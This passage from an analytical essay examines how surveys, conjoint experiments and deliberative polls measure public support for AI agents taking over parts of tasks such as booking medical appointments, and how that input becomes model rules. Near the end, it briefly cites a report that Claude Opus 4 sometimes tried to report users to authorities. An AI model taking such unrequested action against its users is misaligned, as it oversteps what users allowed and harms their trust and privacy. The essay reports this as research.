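| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each employee's views are consistent, but a majority accepts each of the three reasons for the sacrifice, while every employee rejects the sacrifice itself. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The employees can follow the majority views on the reasons and buy the device, or follow their votes on the conclusion and keep the money.

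A hospital could face the same choice if its patients agreed that an agent should book appointments only if it is reliable, private and cheap. Each condition might have a majority who think the agent meets it, even if no patient thinks it meets all three. The hospital could settle the matter by following the majority view on each condition, but List and Pettit point out that people can disagree about which questions come first. One patient might judge reliability and privacy before deciding about the agent, while another might start from the conviction that software should not act for her.

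List and Pettit also prove that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. Any procedure that accepts every consistent set of individual views and treats all people and all questions alike will sometimes produce collective answers that are incomplete or inconsistent.

A group can avoid contradictory answers by leaving some questions undecided. With k questions, the collective answers cannot contradict each other if each needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the group. The lower limit on joint support then guarantees that at least one person holds all the collective answers, and that person's views are consistent.

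The appointment example has six questions, including the one about the whole task, so the threshold is five-sixths, or about 83 percent. At that threshold, the hypothetical public would let the agent find clinics and compare times, and would forbid it to pay without asking. It would have no collective view on summarising symptoms, choosing the clinic or the whole task. The threshold avoids contradictions but leaves half of the questions unanswered.

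Contradictions also disappear if patients can be ordered from the most cautious to the most willing to delegate, with everyone who accepts a step on the willing side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of patients is odd, the majority answers then match those of the patient in the middle. Joint support also reaches its upper limit, because people who accept the least popular step accept all the others. The Microsoft developers differed in how much AI autonomy they generally accepted, which suggests that the public's views might partly follow this pattern, but differences between patients who worry about privacy and those who worry about money would break it.

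### A winning combination that nobody chose

Majority votes on separate questions can select an arrangement that nobody chose, even when no rule connects the questions. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions can receive the fewest votes of all eight combinations. The numbers in this table come from a preprint by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, where they described an election to three political offices. Here, 13 patients each pick their favourite way to divide three steps between themselves and an agent.

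| Who chooses the clinic | Who books | Who pays | Patients who want this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent | Agent | 3 |
| Agent | Agent | Patient | 1 |
| Agent | Patient | Agent | 1 |
| Agent | Patient | Patient | 1 |
| Patient | Agent | Agent | 0 |
| Patient | Agent | Patient | 3 |
| Patient | Patient | Agent | 3 |
| Patient | Patient | Patient | 1 |

The patients vote seven to six on each part of the task, preferring to choose the clinic themselves but have the agent book and pay. A developer who followed these three majorities would build the only arrangement that no patient picked.

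The patients might still find the winning combination acceptable, since Brams and colleagues stress that such a result shows only that it is nobody's first choice. But it can also be far from what people want. If five patients each accept a different three of the appointment's five parts, every part can have 60 percent support while every patient objects to two. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that the winning combination and every combination sufficiently close to it can receive no votes.

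This happened in Los Angeles County in 1990, when about 1.8 million voters faced 28 statewide propositions. Brams and colleagues report that none of them voted for the combination that won there. This is unsurprising, since 28 yes-or-no questions have about 268 million possible combinations. The result for three environmental bond issues on the same ballot is more informative. Fewer than 6 percent of voters chose the winning combination, which approved two and rejected one, while about 26 percent voted for all three and 25 percent against all three.

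Two votes in Congress show how far support for a pair of measures can fall below support for each one. In 1993, about 50 percent of the House of Representatives voted for President Clinton's budget and 54 percent for NAFTA, a trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Based on those shares alone, anywhere from 4 to 50 percent could have backed both. The actual figure was 18 percent, because no Republicans supported the budget and only 40 percent of Democrats supported NAFTA, which most Republicans backed.

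### When one answer depends on another

So far, each person has had a definite view of each part. But a patient might let an agent pay without asking her only if she had chosen the clinic herself. Political scientists call preferences non-separable when what a person wants on one issue depends on what happens on another.

Suppose 10 percent of patients would let the agent pay regardless of who chose the clinic, 50 percent would do so only if they had chosen it themselves, and 40 percent never would. Asked about payment alone, 60 percent will say yes if everyone assumes that the patient chose the clinic, but only 10 percent will if everyone assumes that the agent did. The 15 percent in the original example could mean that one in ten of the patients with conditional views assumed that the patient chose the clinic.

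The order of the questions can change what people assume. If a patient has just refused to let the agent choose a clinic, she may answer the next question, about payment, with a clinic she chose herself in mind. If the payment question comes first, she has to guess who chose the clinic.

Dean Lacy tested this idea in *A Theory of Nonseparable Preferences in Survey Responses* (2001), with a telephone survey in Franklin County, Ohio. Many residents had non-separable preferences on a wide range of issues. The order of the questions affected the overall results on those issues, but not on issues where most people's preferences were separable.

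*Nonseparable Preferences, Measurement Error, and Unstable Survey Responses* (Lacy, 2001) also reports two survey experiments in which non-separable preferences explained the effects of question order, while political knowledge, party and ideology did not. This suggests that better-informed respondents would not solve the problem. The evidence on knowledge may be weak, however, because the Ohio survey measured knowledge with only three factual questions, according to Wikisum's *Lacy*, a set of graduate students' notes with no guarantee of accuracy.

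Conditional preferences can also be common with little effect on the total. In an example from the same notes, 40 percent of people want a Republican Congress whoever is president, and 23 percent want a Democratic one. Another 19 percent want Congress and the president to be from the same party, and 18 percent want them to be from different parties. Support for a Republican Congress is therefore 59 percent under a Republican president and 58 percent under a Democratic one, even though 37 percent of people change which party they want in Congress.

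### Measuring support for the whole

The simplest remedy is to ask the same people about every part and about the whole. The pollster can then count how many accept all five parts instead of estimating a range, and can see which parts people rejected even though they accepted the whole. The survey takes longer, and people may adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. If preferences are non-separable, meaning that a person's answer about one part depends on how the other parts are handled, the separate questions are ambiguous and so is the count.

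Pollsters can publish the joint distribution of these answers, meaning the number of people who gave each combination. Readers could then work out support for an agent that performs any set of parts. This is easy for five yes-or-no questions, which have 32 combinations. Ten questions have 1,024, so a survey of 1,000 people would average about one person per combination, and also publishing respondents' ages and home towns could reveal who they were. The pollster could instead publish joint support only for sets of parts that a real product might perform.

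Conditional questions measure non-separable preferences directly. A pollster can ask, "If you had chosen the clinic yourself, would you let the agent pay without asking?" and ask other respondents the same question about a clinic the agent chose. But in a task with five parts, the answer about each part could depend on which of the other four are delegated. Those four can be combined in 16 ways, so covering every case would take 80 questions. It is more practical to interview a few people first and limit the survey to the conditions they mention.

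Another solution is to have people judge complete arrangements. Brams and colleagues suggest letting voters approve as many combinations as they like, or rank them, but think that ranking more than about eight could become burdensome. A conjoint experiment avoids this burden by showing each person only a few combinations. Researchers vary the features of each option at random, usually ask people to choose between two options at a time, and calculate how much each feature changes an option's chance of being chosen.

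### A conjoint experiment on public services

In *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) used this method to study how the British public wanted the government to process permits. In December 2019, they asked 2,143 people to each judge five pairs of systems for deciding who should get a work visa and five pairs for deciding who should get a residential parking permit. For parking, they randomly told people that officials had either little or a lot of discretion over who got a permit.

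Every system combined an algorithm with a human administrator, and the algorithm made 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the decision. The other features were its accuracy, the cost of each application, whether applicants could appeal, and whether they could find out how the algorithm worked. The visa systems also varied in who had developed the algorithm, and the parking systems in whether the government shared personal data. The table shows, in percentage points, how some of these features changed the chance of choosing a system.

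| Feature | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accuracy instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| £100 per application instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| No right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Human makes 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

People cared more about accuracy, cost and appeals than about how much of the decision a human made. Of the three effects of human involvement in the table, only the one for visas is clearly different from zero. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, people slightly preferred a human to make 25 percent of the decision, and a larger human role did not increase this preference.

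The researchers had expected human involvement to make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, but found little evidence of this. In one exception, where officials had little discretion over parking, the £100 cost put people off about 7 points less if a human made most of the decision. The preferences therefore look mostly separable on average. But if one preference depends on another in opposite ways for different people, the effects can cancel out in the average, as in the Congress example.

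The experiment also cannot show whether people wanted AI to process permits at all, because every option included it. The study predates today's AI agents, and the researchers described the AI as a set of rules for processing data automatically. People could answer quite differently about an agent that can talk with applicants and request documents.

### What conjoint averages leave out

People in a conjoint experiment judge complete options, but researchers usually report the average effect of each feature, which again describes only the parts. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledge that such averages give no insight into any particular combination. They asked 3,000 American adults to choose between medical visits in which an AI model diagnosed a rash. People were 18 points more likely to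 choose a visit if a clinician was present. They were 33 points more likely to choose one if the AI was better than a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. These figures do not show how many people would accept an excellent AI model with no clinician present.

Average effects can also point the opposite way from majority opinion. Suppose 40 percent of patients always pick an agent that asks before paying. The other 60 percent prefer an agent that doesn't ask, but they care more about price and always take the cheaper agent when the prices differ. Researchers show them pairs in which one agent asks and the other doesn't, and randomly make each agent cheap or expensive. The 60 percent pick the agent that asks only when it is cheaper, which happens a quarter of the time. In 55 percent of all choices (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), patients pick the agent that asks, although most would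 prefer one that doesn't.

How important a feature appears depends on the range of values researchers include. For visas, raising the cost from £10 to £100 mattered less than half as much as raising accuracy from 80 to 99 percent. Horvath and colleagues also included a cost of £1,000, which reduced the chance of choosing a system by 20 points and made cost slightly more influential than accuracy. The same caution applies to scores of relative importance. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a survey of 596 people in Singapore, reports a score of 31.5 percent for who is responsible for treatment decisions.

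Choosing between two options doesn't show whether people find either acceptable, so researchers should also ask them to rate each one. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) did both in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries. Proposals for AI regulation that put safety before innovation won 12 percentage points more often. But even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so a proposal's losing a comparison did not mean that people opposed it. The researchers varied only three features to keep the comparisons manageable, and this limit is a real drawback when a task has many parts.

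For the appointment, a conjoint experiment could vary who performs each of the five parts, which gives 32 arrangements. If 1,000 people each judged six pairs, every arrangement would receive about 375 ratings. The pollster could then report the share of people who found each arrangement acceptable, not only the average effect of each part. Each share would have a margin of error of at least 5 percentage points.

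### When people can choose their own settings

Wheeler and colleagues treat delegation as something people configure, so one patient can allow automatic payments while another forbids them. When a choice affects nobody else, letting each patient decide is a good answer to the paradoxes, provided the product offers the necessary settings and people use them. There may then be no need to find an arrangement that the public accepts, though the joint distribution would still help a developer decide which ready-made combinations to offer.

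But a developer has to choose default settings, and many patients may never change them. A default that follows the majority on each part would have the agent find clinics, compare times and summarise symptoms, but leave the choice of clinic to the patient and ask before paying. If patients who would allow more don't mind making those decisions themselves, between 50 and 75 percent of the invented public would accept this default. If they do mind, because the interruptions defeat the purpose of having an agent, between 0 and 65 percent would accept it.

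In other cases, people have no settings to change. Visa applicants cannot choose how much of the decision the Home Office leaves to an algorithm, and a hospital may buy one booking system for all its patients. Individual choices can also affect other people. A patient whose agent checks for cancellations every few minutes may take a slot from someone who has to phone the clinic and cannot turn the agent off.

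## Using deliberation to check whether agreement lasts

A hospital that plans to buy one booking system for all its patients may want to know whether their opinions of it will last. Someone who has spent less than a minute on a survey question might answer differently after hearing how the system works, what could go wrong and what other patients think. A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample before and after balanced briefing and moderated discussion, so it can show which agreements remain, which disappear and which are new.

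### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to estimate what the public would think about an issue if it had a good opportunity to consider it. Organisers recruit and survey a sample that is as close to random as they can manage. They then give participants arguments for and against each proposal, in briefing materials that an advisory committee has checked for balance. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and prepare questions for a panel of experts with competing views. After hearing the answers, they take the survey again. A control group usually takes both surveys without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

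The groups do not have to reach a consensus. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, list guidelines that tell moderators not to express opinions, ask for a show of hands or correct false statements. On the online platform they helped build at Stanford University, software moderates by running a queue of speakers, limiting how long each can talk and prompting people who have been quiet. The paper cites a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video call with a moderator, or on the platform without a human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

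The discussions can be short. For a 2025 forum on AI agents, the organisers assigned 535 people to groups scheduled to meet for 2.5 hours each. Participants spent a total of 903 hours in the groups, or about 1.7 hours per person. The groups had 88 scheduled hours combined, and normally only one person in a group speaks at a time, so each person had at most about ten minutes to speak on average.

### Where the level of detail comes in

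The number of proposals people agree on depends partly on how finely the organisers divide them. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus. If the organisers had merged ten of the approved recommendations into one, the same residents would have approved 26 of just over 40.

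The briefing adds detail even when the proposals stay broad. If it mentions a risk such as an unexpected charge, part of any change in opinion may be an unpacking effect, which a longer survey question could also have produced. The Stanford platform also displays arguments that the organisers have vetted, and prompts people to discuss the ones their group has neglected. This helps groups discuss the same issues, but gives whoever wrote the arguments considerable influence over which issues those are.

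Participants can also assume safeguards that the proposal doesn't mention. In a discussion of AI glasses that record on their own, one person expected that "there will be settings just like there are with our computer". Someone who supports the proposal for that reason is supporting glasses whose recording can be turned off. The question then means something different to that person in the second survey, even though its wording is the same.

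### The Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents

In November 2025, Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before finalising an action.

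Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern. It adds that people wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred that agents ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. Neither account gives percentages or the question wording. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies, but does not appear to have published results.

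Deliberation may not have made people more willing to delegate risky tasks. An agent that needs approval before paying is doing a different task from one that pays alone. A patient who accepts the first but rejects the second may have held both views from the start.

Researchers need to ask about both versions before and after the discussion. Comparing answers about the same version across the two surveys shows whether people changed their minds, and comparing answers about the two versions within one survey shows how much the safeguard matters.

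### The same task with and without permission

Another forum that month did this for AI glasses. It was one of the Community Forums that Meta has worked on with the Stanford lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 forum, which was about chatbots. The 2024 forum was about agents. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published detailed results for the 319 Americans in the 2025 forum on AI glasses, and its companion report (2026) covers 261 people in India.

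Participants rated three proposals about what the glasses should record. In the first, the glasses "independently decide when to capture content without my involvement". In the second, they work out what to capture but "interrupt my experience to ask me for permission first". In the third, they capture only what the wearer tells them to. The table shows the percentage who supported each.

| What the glasses do | US before | US after | India before | India after |
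|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record without asking | 18.2 | 16.0 | 52.5 | 39.4 |
| Ask before recording | 41.3 | 46.0 | 70.1 | 76.1 |
| Record only when told to | 72.5 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 81.2 |

(The text of the Indian report gives 29.4 percent for recording without asking after deliberation, but the answers in its table add up to 100 only with 39.4.)

Most of the openness to glasses that ask existed before deliberation. In the United States, initial support for them was 23 percentage points higher than for glasses that don't ask, and in India it was 18 points higher. Deliberation raised support for glasses that ask by only 5 points in the United States and 6 in India, and their average rating did not change significantly in either country.

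Opposition to glasses that record without asking rose from 54.7 to 72.7 percent in the United States and from 30.1 to 51.8 percent in India. By the end, support for glasses that ask first was 30 points higher than support for those that don't in the United States, and 37 points higher in India. In India, the gap had widened mainly because support for recording without asking fell. In the United States, that support was already low and fell by only 2 points, but the average rating for recording without asking dropped significantly, while the rating for glasses that ask barely moved. If the forum on agents followed the same pattern, any apparent shift in favor of agents that need approval might mainly reflect lower opinions of agents that don't.

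That is only a possibility, because glasses that record bystanders raise privacy problems that a booking agent does not. The proposals also differed in more than permission. The version without permission had the glasses "always" processing the wearer's surroundings, and the version with permission mentioned being interrupted. Everyone rated all three, so people may have marked one down because they preferred another.

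### Eight in ten want to be asked

The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs regular international surveys called Global Dialogues. In the sixth round, more than 1,000 people considered how AI should behave when handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics. The project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting, even if this makes them slower.

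Mentioning slowness improved the question, because nearly everyone is likely to say an agent should ask permission when no downside is mentioned. But the question was about high-stakes settings, so the result doesn't show that people want an agent to ask before comparing clinic times. The summary also reports only one set of answers, rather than answers from before and after discussion, so it can't show whether discussion would change the preference.

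The eight in ten figure from Global Dialogues is compatible with the 46 percent of Americans who supported glasses that ask before recording. The Global Dialogues result shows which of two systems people prefer, and someone can prefer an agent that asks to one that doesn't while wanting neither. Most of the Americans in the glasses forum wanted a device that waits for instructions, an option the Global Dialogues result does not include.

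The survey is not fully independent evidence for the Industry-Wide Forum's findings either, because the Collective Intelligence Project advised the forum and says its own survey findings were informing it.

### When people stop saying "don't know"

The American report on AI glasses contains 27 proposals about what the glasses should record and who should decide how people use them. At a consensus threshold of 70 percent, participants agreed on three of these before deliberating and ten afterwards.

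But the share of people who answered "don't know" or gave no answer fell for all 27 proposals. For glasses that ask permission, it fell from 14.9 to 4.4 percent. Among people who gave an opinion, support for those glasses was 48.5 percent before deliberation (41.3 ÷ 85.1) and 48.1 percent after (46.0 ÷ 95.6), so the apparent rise of 5 points came entirely from fewer people being unsure.

Repeating this calculation for all 27 proposals gives nine agreements before deliberation and ten after. In the four new agreements, participants opposed glasses that record on their own, both today and ten years from now, wanted workplaces and schools to set their own rules, and rejected having no rules at all there. Three earlier agreements fell below the threshold, but only by a few points, which could be chance in a sample of this size.

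Agreement can appear to rise a lot or hardly at all after discussion, depending on how the pollster treats people who are unsure. Including them is reasonable for measuring how many people hold a view, since forming one is a real change. Excluding them is better for judging whether discussion brought people with opinions closer together. Pollsters can easily publish both figures. Even then, the totals can hide people who switched sides in opposite directions, which only a table of each person's answers before and after discussion would reveal.

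The new opinions did not always come with much understanding of AI. The share of Americans who could define an AI hallucination (false output presented as fact) rose from 38 to 55 percent. The share who knew how AI models learn rose from 40 to 47 percent, while the share who could say what kind of data language models use barely changed, at only 13 percent. People may not need to know this to decide whether they want to be asked before a recording, but they would need to know something about errors to judge an agent that handles their symptoms.

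### What a control group can separate

Opinions can change between two surveys because of the news, or because answering the first survey started people thinking. A control group experiences both. If P₁ and P₂ are support among participants before and after, and C₁ and C₂ are support in the control group, the effect of the event is:

(P₂ − P₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

Suppose support for a booking agent rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants in a deliberation event and from 50 to 55 percent in the control group. Researchers would then attribute 7 of the 12 points to the event. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is most plausible when researchers assign people to the groups at random.

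The American report on AI glasses compares the control group with the participants only before the event. The two groups had similar ages, education and opinions, which suggests that the participants were not unusual. But the report doesn't adjust the participants' before-and-after figures for any change in the control group, so some of the rise in opposition to autonomous recording could have happened without the event.

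In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that help make decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and a control group of 273 nationally, and 52 participants and a control group of 67 in Colorado. Because these groups are small, a comparison of participants and controls after the event has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado if opinion is roughly evenly split. The topic also differs from delegation, since these algorithms help make decisions about people who did not choose to use them.

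The margins are wider still if people in the same discussion group end up with similar views. If n people meet in groups of m, and a share r of the variation in their answers lies between groups, they provide as much information as this many independent respondents:

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

For 503 people in groups of ten, with 5 percent of the variation between groups, the result is about 347.

A control group also cannot show which part of the event changed people's minds. Participants read the briefing, talked to each other and listened to experts, and 56.5 percent of the Americans in the glasses forum also used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing. The control group did none of this, so the comparison measures only the combined effect.

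*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) partly separated the effect of discussing an issue from the effects of being invited and preparing. People from New Haven, Connecticut, and nearby towns met to discuss expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. The researchers randomly chose which issue each group would discuss first, and surveyed everyone between the two discussions. By then, all the participants had had the same opportunity to prepare for both issues but had discussed only one. The discussions changed opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, but had little effect on opinions about the airport, a familiar local dispute. For people who have never used a booking agent, delegating to one is probably more like revenue sharing, so discussion may change their opinions too.

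This design also solves the problem that people who attend a deliberation may differ from a control group who only fill in surveys. Gelauff and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Arnesen and others, on AI in the public sector, that likewise compared two groups who had discussed different topics.

Organisers can also survey people more often. In 2017, participants in a South Korean deliberative poll considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) uses surveys from the poll taken before participants received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. Comparing them shows whether opinions changed before or after the second of these surveys. But everyone went through the stages in the same order, so late changes could be a delayed response to the materials.

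The same paper tested a much cheaper approach, replacing the participants with 498 AI agents built from their answers to the initial survey. The agents failed to reproduce the panel's starting opinions or the later changes in those opinions.

### Disagreement can become more orderly

Deliberation can be useful even when agreement does not increase. Suppose patients rank three ways of booking an appointment, and a third of them hold each of these rankings:

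| Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|
| Patient books | Agent books with approval | Agent books alone |
| Agent books with approval | Agent books alone | Patient books |
| Agent books alone | Patient books | Agent books with approval |

Two-thirds of patients prefer booking for themselves to using an agent that needs approval, two-thirds prefer an agent that needs approval to one that acts alone, and two-thirds prefer an agent that acts alone to booking for themselves. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the hospital picks, most patients would prefer one specific alternative.

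The patients in the last row cause the circle by ranking the compromise, an agent with approval, last, perhaps because they think checking an agent's work is more trouble than doing it. Suppose discussion persuades them that approval takes only a few seconds, and they swap their second and last choices. Two-thirds of patients would then prefer an agent with approval to each alternative. First choices would still be split three ways, so a survey that asked only for favourites would find no change.

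Political scientists call the new rankings single-peaked, meaning that the options have an order, here from least to most delegation, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean measured single-peakedness in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013) by finding the largest share of people whose rankings fit the same order. In the example, that share rises from two-thirds to 100 percent.

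In data from several deliberative polls, deliberation tended to bring participants' rankings closer to a shared order. This effect was larger for issues that had received less public attention and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement about which option was best did not generally increase.

The researchers did not study AI, and two of them, Fishkin and Luskin, had long worked on deliberative polling. But their result suggests that organisers should collect rankings, or ratings of every option from the same people, and check how well they fit a single ordering of the options. The lab already has such ratings for the three kinds of AI glasses, but its published averages cannot show how many people rated the glasses that ask permission below both other kinds.

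*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses deliberative polls as a standard for judging AI's influence on people's views. It notes that these polls can reduce polarisation on complex policy questions, as distinct from symbolic issues tied to people's identities. The question of how much an agent may do without approval is probably closer to a complex policy question, while a general question about AI could become a matter of identity.

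### How long the new opinions last

The Industry-Wide Forum aimed to provide what Stanford calls "durable steers" for AI companies. A survey at the end of an event can show that opinions held up through a few hours of argument, but not whether they will last a year. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 500 American voters who had spent a weekend discussing national issues. About a year later, their voting still differed from that of a control group. The researchers attribute this to greater political engagement, so the difference in voting does not show that people kept the same opinions on each issue.

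AI also changes faster than most policy issues. In Meta's 2023 forum, 54 percent of American participants thought after deliberating that AI had a positive impact on their lives. In 2025, the share in a new sample was 38 percent before deliberation and 47 percent after. Deliberation increased that share both times, but the 2023 figure was no longer a good guide to what a newly informed public would think.

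### Who chooses the questions

A company that pays for a deliberation has an interest in the answers and can influence them by deciding what people discuss. One guiding question of Meta's forum on agents was "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, 2025), which presupposes that they should. Participants could object during the discussion, but those most opposed to proactive agents had to express their view as a preference about how such agents work.

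The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects* summarises a paper by Malkin and Alnemr that examines these projects as a group, looking at who commissions them, what they let participants decide and what results from them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly independent of both the leading AI developers and national governments.

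The organisers' main defence is that outsiders check the materials. Academics and non-profit groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, reviewed the Industry-Wide Forum's briefing for balance and accuracy, and some of them also sat on the expert panels. The results do not always suit the sponsor. After deliberating, most Americans opposed glasses that record on their own, and only 36 percent thought AI glasses would help them do what they want in daily life. Company involvement may also make it more likely that someone acts on the answers. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* says that the teams developing its wearables receive briefings on the work.

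These are good answers to the charge that the organisers rig the debate, but weaker answers to the concern about the agenda. Reviewers can confirm that the arguments for and against each proposal are fair without asking whether a different list of proposals would have led to different conclusions. Participants may not notice a narrow agenda either. In the glasses forum, 20 percent of American participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, but the question was about the discussion software, not the choice of proposals.

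Organisers could test the effect of the agenda by randomly assigning groups to different agendas, just as a split-sample experiment varies a survey question. Some groups might discuss whether an agent should book appointments, while others discuss the five parts. Everyone would answer the same questions about both at the end. The Industry-Wide Forum held 68 group meetings over two sessions, so it had enough parallel groups to try this, although an experiment of that size would detect only fairly large effects.

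## Turning public answers into rules for AI behaviour

A developer who knows what the public wants still has to turn that into instructions for an AI system. Companies put many of these instructions in a model specification, a document stating how they intend their AI models to behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. A specification has to cover far more situations than a survey can, so anyone basing one on the public's answers has to generalise from them.

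Three published experiments have turned public input into rules or criteria for AI models. They differ mainly in what they asked people to judge.

| What people judged | Published | What they did | Who produced the rules or criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, such as "AI should be respectful" | 2024 | Voted to agree, disagree or pass | Researchers merged and reworded popular statements |
| Cases, each with four replies to one request | 2025 | Ranked the replies | Researchers and an AI model looked for patterns |
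| Criteria for a good reply to one request | 2026 | Rated criteria and wrote their own | An AI model, with human review, picked up to four per request |

All three mostly concern what a chatbot should say, so applying their results to delegated actions is an inference. The difference matters because a reader can ignore a bad answer, but an agent that pays the wrong clinic has already spent the money. The Industry-Wide Forum asked about agents directly.

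### Voting on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained a language model on principles from the American public. The 1,002 adults who took part in 2023 used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant suggestions, leaving 275 statements with an average of at most about 139 votes each.

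The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. To calculate it, software sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns and estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement. It then multiplies the shares together. This experiment had two groups, so if a₁ and a₂ are the shares that agree, the formula is:

consensus = a₁ × a₂

If everyone in a large group agrees but only 40 percent of a small group does, the score is 0.40, however small the second group is. The score therefore gives minorities who vote alike more protection than a simple count of supporters would. But only agreement with a statement raises the score. If 15 percent of each group agreed that an agent may pay without asking, the score would be about 0.02, even though the public largely agrees that it may not. That view could enter the rules only if someone put the opposite statement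 to a vote.

The researchers built the public constitution by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution. They wanted the two documents to be comparable and the training to work. This produced a cutoff score of about 0.723, which nobody had chosen as a consensus threshold. Reaching the same score also takes more agreement within each group as the number of groups rises. With equal support in every group, 0.723 requires about 85 percent agreement in each of two groups, but about 90 percent in each of three.

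Participants mostly agreed with each other. For the median statement, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points. However, many of the statements were very general, and the voters Prothro and Grigg surveyed agreed on principles but disagreed about how to apply them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may accept a principle but disagree about how an AI model should put it into practice.

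Some of the statements conflicted. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) notes that one proposed statement was that AI should accept people whatever their race, age, religion or sexual orientation, while another was that developers should keep the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) out of its training. A person could hold both views, but a developer would struggle to train a model on them together. The organisers' filtering removed this conflict but left others. For example, the instruction to be as helpful as possible to the user can conflict with the safety instructions.

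Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left any trade-offs to the model. They also could not tell how many people would accept the whole constitution, because each participant voted on only about 38 statements, and high support for each principle does not guarantee that many people support all of them.

Even light editing can change what people agreed to. In the training method, a model compares two responses, so the researchers changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". This turned a minimum standard into a goal with no upper limit, and someone who wants an AI model to be respectful may not want it to be as respectful as possible, at the expense of being brief or frank.

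The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost identically on a broad test of knowledge and language (72.3 and 72.4 percent) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 percent). The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Human raters found the models about equally helpful and slightly preferred Anthropic's for harmlessness. These results show that a company can train a model on public input without making it noticeably less capable. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, so they couldn't tell whether the public model did what the participants wanted.

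The experiment is also dated in a way that matters for delegation. The organisers removed the statement that AI should report illegal activity because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. In 2025, He and colleagues cited a report from Anthropic that its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities. A survey about agents now has to ask about actions that the organisers could reasonably leave out in 2023.

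### What 80 percent agreement means

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people from 19 countries judged cases instead of principles, without having to read the Model Spec. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts that a user might send to a chatbot, on subjects where the best reply is a matter of opinion. They ranked four replies to each prompt and explained their choices.

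OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec, and reports that people agreed with this model about 80 percent of the time. That figure does not measure how often people agreed with each other.

Suppose people and a model each choose between two replies to ten requests. In the first group, 80 percent of people choose the same reply as the model on each request, so two random people agree 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). In the second group, everyone chooses the model's reply on eight requests and the other reply on the remaining two, so any two people always agree. Both groups agree with the model 80 percent of the time. Any change to the rules would leave some people in the first group unhappy, while changing the rules for two requests would satisfy everyone in the second.

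The 80 percent figure may also depend as much on the ranking model as on the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the model's earlier training used data related to human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules. The model might have predicted people's rankings fairly well without the rules. Researchers could check this by having the same model rank the replies without the Model Spec and measuring how far the agreement falls.

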